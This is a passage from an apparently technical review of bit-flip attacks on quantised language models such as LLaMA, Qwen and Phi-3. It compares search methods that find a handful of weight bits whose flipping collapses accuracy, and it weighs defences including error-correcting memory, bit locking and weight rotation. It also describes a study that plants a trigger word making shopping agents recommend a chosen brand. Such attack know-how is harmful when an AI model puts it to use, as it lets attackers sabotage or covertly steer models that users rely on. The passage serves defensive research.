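| GenBFA, 8-bit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | most significant bits in attention and feed-forward weights | loss of 7 | MMLU astronomy questions | all but 5,872 weights | evolutionary | 3 | 8,000–9,000 loss measurements | none |
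| FlipLLM, 8-bit LLaMA 3.1 8B | most significant bits | "near-random", no figure | 570 MMLU questions | all but 8,000 weights | Q-learning | 5 | 18 hours | none |
| SBFA, 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | bits whose flip stays in the layer's range | MMLU below 25% | 200 examples for slopes, 100 for accuracy | all but 100 flips | test each, keep the worst | 1 | 18 minutes on a larger model | 1, so this is a minimum |
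| Deep Neural Lesion, Qwen3-30B-A3B | sign bits in the first five blocks | none fixed; score fell to 0% | 50 maths problems, after the choice | all but the largest weights | take the top of the list | 2 | one reading of the weights | none |

Only the single flips found by BFAVerifier and SBFA are known to be minimum sets. The other five counts are upper bounds.

GenBFA's evaluation set is probably smaller than it appears. Khalil and Hoque report that its search measures the loss on only the first four astronomy questions. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) followed GenBFA's public code and also used a batch of four MMLU questions.

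### What each search throws away

The integer program searches only the last layer. The other approximate methods rank bits or weights by a score that is quick to compute, discard nearly all of them and choose from the rest. Progressive Bit Search discards the second-best flip in a sensitive layer, even if it would do more harm than the best flip in any other layer. GenBFA and FlipLLM exclude the lower bits and all combinations across layers. SBFA leaves out weights with flat slopes, and Deep Neural Lesion leaves out small weights. BFAVerifier discards a parameter only after proving its flips harmless, so it misses no harmful flips within the limits of its search.

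The ranking can also determine where the damaging bits appear to be. Khalil and Hoque advise hardware designers to concentrate protection on attention matrices and normalisation layers, where FlipLLM found most of its bits. Both teams attacked LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, though possibly in different number formats, and Guo and colleagues found many critical bits in its feed-forward matrices, which that advice would leave exposed.

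SANAI is a defence that hides error-correcting codes inside a model's weights, so it too has to rank layers. On Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, ranking by weight size selected 32 large matrices, while a ranking that included gradients selected 118 small ones. Each selection held 39% of the weights. A ten-flip attack hit only weights that the size ranking had left out.

A search can also miss a small set of critical weights within its own shortlist. When Rahaman and colleagues ran GenBFA on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they started from 1,174,405 weights in one matrix and still had 1,018,082 after 100 generations, whereas Das and colleagues had started from 5,872 weights and finished with three. Yet flipping only the ten top-ranked weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct reduced MMLU accuracy from 71% to 27%, close to guessing.

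The search may have gone wrong because the extra flips undid much of the damage done by the ten. Perplexity was 64,978 after the ten flips but only 916 after all 1,174,405, and the ranking implies that the larger set includes the ten. A search that begins with such a set starts close to its loss cut-off, so most attempts to remove weights may push the loss below that cut-off, even though a tiny subset would be enough to make the model fail.

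### Why gradient search seems to need 850 flips, or one

Published results for gradient-based search differ widely. It needed 850 flips in one paper, failed after 500 in another and succeeded with a single flip in a third. Only the 850-flip result is for a Llama model.

| Tested by | Model and format | Bits allowed | Flips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalil and Hoque | LLaMA 3.1 8B, 8-bit | not stated | 850 | MMLU 0.95% |
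| Almalky, Zhou and colleagues | Qwen-1.8B, 32-bit floating point | sign bits | 500 | SST-2 still 94% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen-1.8B, 32-bit floating point | any, within the layer's range | 13 | SST-2 1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, 8-bit | any, within the layer's range | 1 | SST-2 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, 8-bit | any | 2 | SST-2 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 8-bit | any | 3 | MMLU 0% |
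| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 8-bit | any, within the layer's range | 7 | MMLU 7% |
| Liu and Chen | eight models up to 14 billion weights, 8-bit | linear-layer weights | 2–18 | perplexity above 100 |

The restriction to sign bits probably explains the failure after 500 flips. The success with one flip was on a different model and an easier test.

The figure of 850 is harder to explain, but the most likely cause is the implementation. Khalil and Hoque describe their baseline only as the core method of *DeepHammer*. If their program ranked the bits once by gradient and worked down the list, it left out the tests and recalculated gradients that make the original search effective. Part of the gap may also come from the stopping point, since they give the count at 0.95% accuracy rather than when accuracy first fell below 25%. The number format can't be the reason, because the other 8-bit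 models in the table needed 18 flips or fewer.

An experiment with a different goal shows how much those steps can matter. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked shopping agents, language models that carry out a task in several steps and call outside tools. They tried to make the agent recommend a chosen brand whenever a trigger word appeared in the request. Their search repeatedly takes the 50 weights with the largest gradients, tests every bit in them and keeps the best flip. With 50 flips, it succeeded on 92.6% to 99.2% of requests across six models. When they chose the flips by gradient size alone, success fell to between 5.6% and 29.6%.

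The Phi-3-mini results show that even a careful greedy search is unreliable. The search needed one flip with the range limit and two without it, although removing the limit only adds addressable bits and so can't raise the minimum.

The other results in the table show that gradient methods can find small sets of flips that work together. A gradient search needed three flips on one Llama model, fewer than the five FlipLLM needed on a closely related one. This contradicts Khalil and Hoque, who take the 850 flips as proof that gradient methods can't find such sets.

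### Checks on a claimed minimal set

The check that needs the least compute is to leave out each bit in turn and measure accuracy again. For FlipLLM's set this takes five runs, and if the model still fails in any of them, the remaining bits form a smaller set. Neither Rakin and colleagues nor Khalil and Hoque report doing this. Liu and Chen came close, since they individually tested each critical bit they had traced.

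Restarting from other samples or random seeds is more common. Rakin and colleagues ran five trials, Guo and colleagues three, and Khalil and colleagues 15 in the companion paper to FlipLLM. Guo and colleagues report their best run as the main result, while the others report a median or an average.

Searching other layers can show whether the first choice of layer missed a better set of flips. Guo and colleagues searched again without their most vulnerable matrix, and *DeepHammer* reports a similar test. Khalil and Hoque leave combinations across layers to future work.

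Testing on data not used in the search can show whether the flips broke the model or only its answers to the search questions. Most of the language-model papers include such a test. Das and colleagues searched with astronomy questions and tested on the rest of MMLU, Khalil and Hoque also tested on MMLU-Pro, and Guo and colleagues used three other benchmarks. Whether a model counts as failed can also depend on the measure. In Rahaman and colleagues' tests, three flips lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 79.2% to 23.5%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 7.74 to 7.84. Its perplexity was still below a failure limit of 100 after 28 flips.

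A claim that one search beats another also depends on both being tuned equally well. Khalil and Hoque fixed FlipLLM's settings after preliminary tuning but ran GenBFA with the settings from its own paper. Guo and colleagues copied GenBFA's results but ran the greedy search themselves, giving it three runs, as they did their own method. The agent study ran three older attacks without the specially designed triggers they rely on, because an attacker can't edit a user's request, and it acknowledges that the attacks lose most of their effectiveness without them.

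### What a higher count shows about a defence

Papers on defences often report that a search needs more flips after the defence is added. Suppose a greedy search needs 10 flips to break the original model and 80 to break the defended one. The minimum number of flips needed is then at most 10 for the original model and at most 80 for the defended one. Both bounds would hold even if a single flip could break each model, so the experiment doesn't show that the minimum rose. Showing that would require proving that no set of 10 or fewer flips breaks the defended model.

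By contrast, a search that breaks the defended model with four flips proves that the defence doesn't guarantee protection against four flips.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data, commonly 8 for every 64-bit word. A small version of the code shows how it works. It has seven positions, with data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in 1, 2 and 4. The check bits make the number of 1s even in three overlapping groups:

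- check 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position to correct. An eighth bit keeps the total number of 1s even, so the memory can distinguish one flip in a word, which it corrects, from two, which it can only detect. Three flips can look like one, and the memory may then "correct" the wrong bit.

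Khalil and Hoque applied this protection to the bits FlipLLM had found. LLaMA 3.1 8B then scored 69.8% on MMLU, against 0.21% without protection, and they conclude that the memory completely neutralises the attack. But the flips were all in different words, and the memory corrects any single flip in a word, whether or not it is critical. The result therefore followed from the code's design and gives no information about other failing sets. Corrected weights are identical to the originals, so LLaMA should have returned to its original 69.9%. Unexpectedly, all three models they tested ended 0.1 points below their original scores.

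By contrast, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, call error-correcting codes "ineffective against targeted adversarial flips". Both claims are too general, because how well the codes work depends on how many of the chosen flips fall in the same word.

The code gives a lower bound if it covers all the weights and the system stops whenever it detects an error it can't correct. One or two flips then can't silently change any weight, so silent failure takes at least three flips. This bound holds for every model and can be established without a search.

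That guarantee disappears if designers protect only the places where a search found critical bits, as Khalil and Hoque suggest to save cost. In SANAI's tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, protecting 10% or 20% of the weights left the attacked matrix unprotected, and ten flips did as much damage as with no defence. Protecting 30% covered the matrix, and accuracy returned to 71%. But the attack was the same in each test, and an attacker could search the other 70% of the weights. Rahaman and colleagues also tried an attack adapted to the defence, with up to 1.17 million flips, but every flip was in protected weights.

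In one of their image experiments, they protected 10% of a ResNet-18 with an error-correcting code and made 500 flips chosen by greedy search. The code corrected every error in the protected tenth, but the flips outside it reduced ImageNet accuracy to 1.5%.

### Locking the bits that a search found

The agent study tested this kind of partial protection. Wang and colleagues assumed a defender who knows which bits their attack ranks as most critical and can make them impossible to flip. They locked 50, 75 and then 100 of these bits and attacked again. With 100 locked, the attack still succeeded on 90.5% to 95.2% of requests, and its success rate fell by no more than five percentage points on any model.

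The original attack used at most 50 flips, so the later attacks must have relied largely on other bits. These models therefore have several quite different sets of bits that an attacker can flip to succeed. Flipping these bits changes the agent's recommendations without destroying its accuracy, so the sizes of the sets give no bound for the problem with threshold τ. The study also reports success at a fixed budget of 50 flips, so locking may have raised the number of flips needed, for instance from 30 to 45, without changing the success rate much.

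### Rotated Robustness

Rotated Robustness, the defence that Liu and Chen propose, changes the whole model instead of guarding chosen bits. It addresses the unusually strong signals that magnify an error in any weight they pass through. The defence multiplies the signals X entering a layer by a matrix Q and the weights W by its transpose:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Q is orthogonal, meaning that QQᵀ leaves everything unchanged, so the layer computes the same output apart from rounding. For two signals a and b, the basic step is:

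(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

The defence mixes neighbouring signals, so a signal of 6 beside a signal of 0 becomes two signals of 4.24. Each further level of mixing doubles the number of positions that share the signal and divides its size by √2. The 6 contributes about 0.27 to each position when it is spread over 512 of them, so an error in one weight does far less harm. The defence mixes the strongest signals through the most levels. The mixing adds 5% to 14% to the time for reading a prompt and up to 10% to the time for generating each token.

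Liu and Chen ran a new greedy search on each defended model, recomputing the gradients after every flip. Without the defence, all eight models failed, meaning their perplexity rose above 100, within 2 to 18 flips. With it, OPT-125M took 79 flips, Qwen2.5-0.5B took 99, and the other six didn't fail within 100. An existing rotation method designed to improve quantisation also kept five of the eight from failing within 100 flips, so part of the benefit comes from rotation in general.

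The rise is too large to be chance variation between greedy runs. A control experiment also supports the proposed mechanism. Liu and Chen kept the amount of mixing the same but assigned it to signals at random. After 100 flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 181,000 with random assignment and 5.31 with the real method.

The attacker adapted to the defence only in part, running the same greedy search with access to the defended weights and their gradients. Liu and Chen don't report testing the defended models against SBFA, which has found smaller sets of flips. Their tests also leave out flips in the scales, the normalisation parameters and the extra data that describes the rotation.

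A separate test assumes an attacker who knows the rotation. Liu and Chen took one known critical flip in each of three models and counted the bit changes needed to recreate its effect in the defended weights. The counts were 1,906 for OPT-125M, 6,133 for Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 for Llama-2-7B. These are the changes needed to repeat an old attack, and a new one can need far fewer. Their own greedy search broke the defended OPT-125M with 79 flips, compared with 1,906 to recreate the known one. They state that the counts are not a lower bound on all possible attacks.

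### The case for raising the cost of known searches

Defenders can reply that a defence is useful even if nobody can prove how many flips it withstands, because real attackers have limited means. Liu and Chen point out that Rowhammer produces only sparse flips in certain memory locations, so an attack that needs 80 particular flips may be impractical even if one that needs five is feasible. SANAI makes a similar argument with measurements on Qwen2-0.5B. Without the defence, 26 flips were enough to make the model fail. With it, an attacker who knew the code and its layout needed about 600, 23 times as many, to do the same damage. When a secret key hid the layout, 1,300 flips had no effect.

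The reply is stronger still for accidental memory errors, because no one is choosing the worst bits. The relevant measure is then the failure rate under random flips, which can be estimated by repeated trials. Liu and Chen saw no failures in 1,000 trials on each of four defended models. For Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed in 3.4% of trials without the defence, this is overwhelming evidence of improvement. The other three had failed only once or twice in 1,000 trials, and at those rates there is a 14% to 37% chance of seeing no failures even if the defence has no effect. For them the better evidence is the worst perplexity in any trial, which on Llama-2-7B fell from 934 to 6.36.

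A defence's added protection against a deliberate attacker lasts only until someone tries a better search, and trying one takes little computation. SBFA takes less than 20 minutes on a model with 14.8 billion weights, and Deep Neural Lesion only has to read the weights. A defence paper could therefore run several different searches on the defended model, each over every bit an attacker could reach, and report the smallest failing set found.
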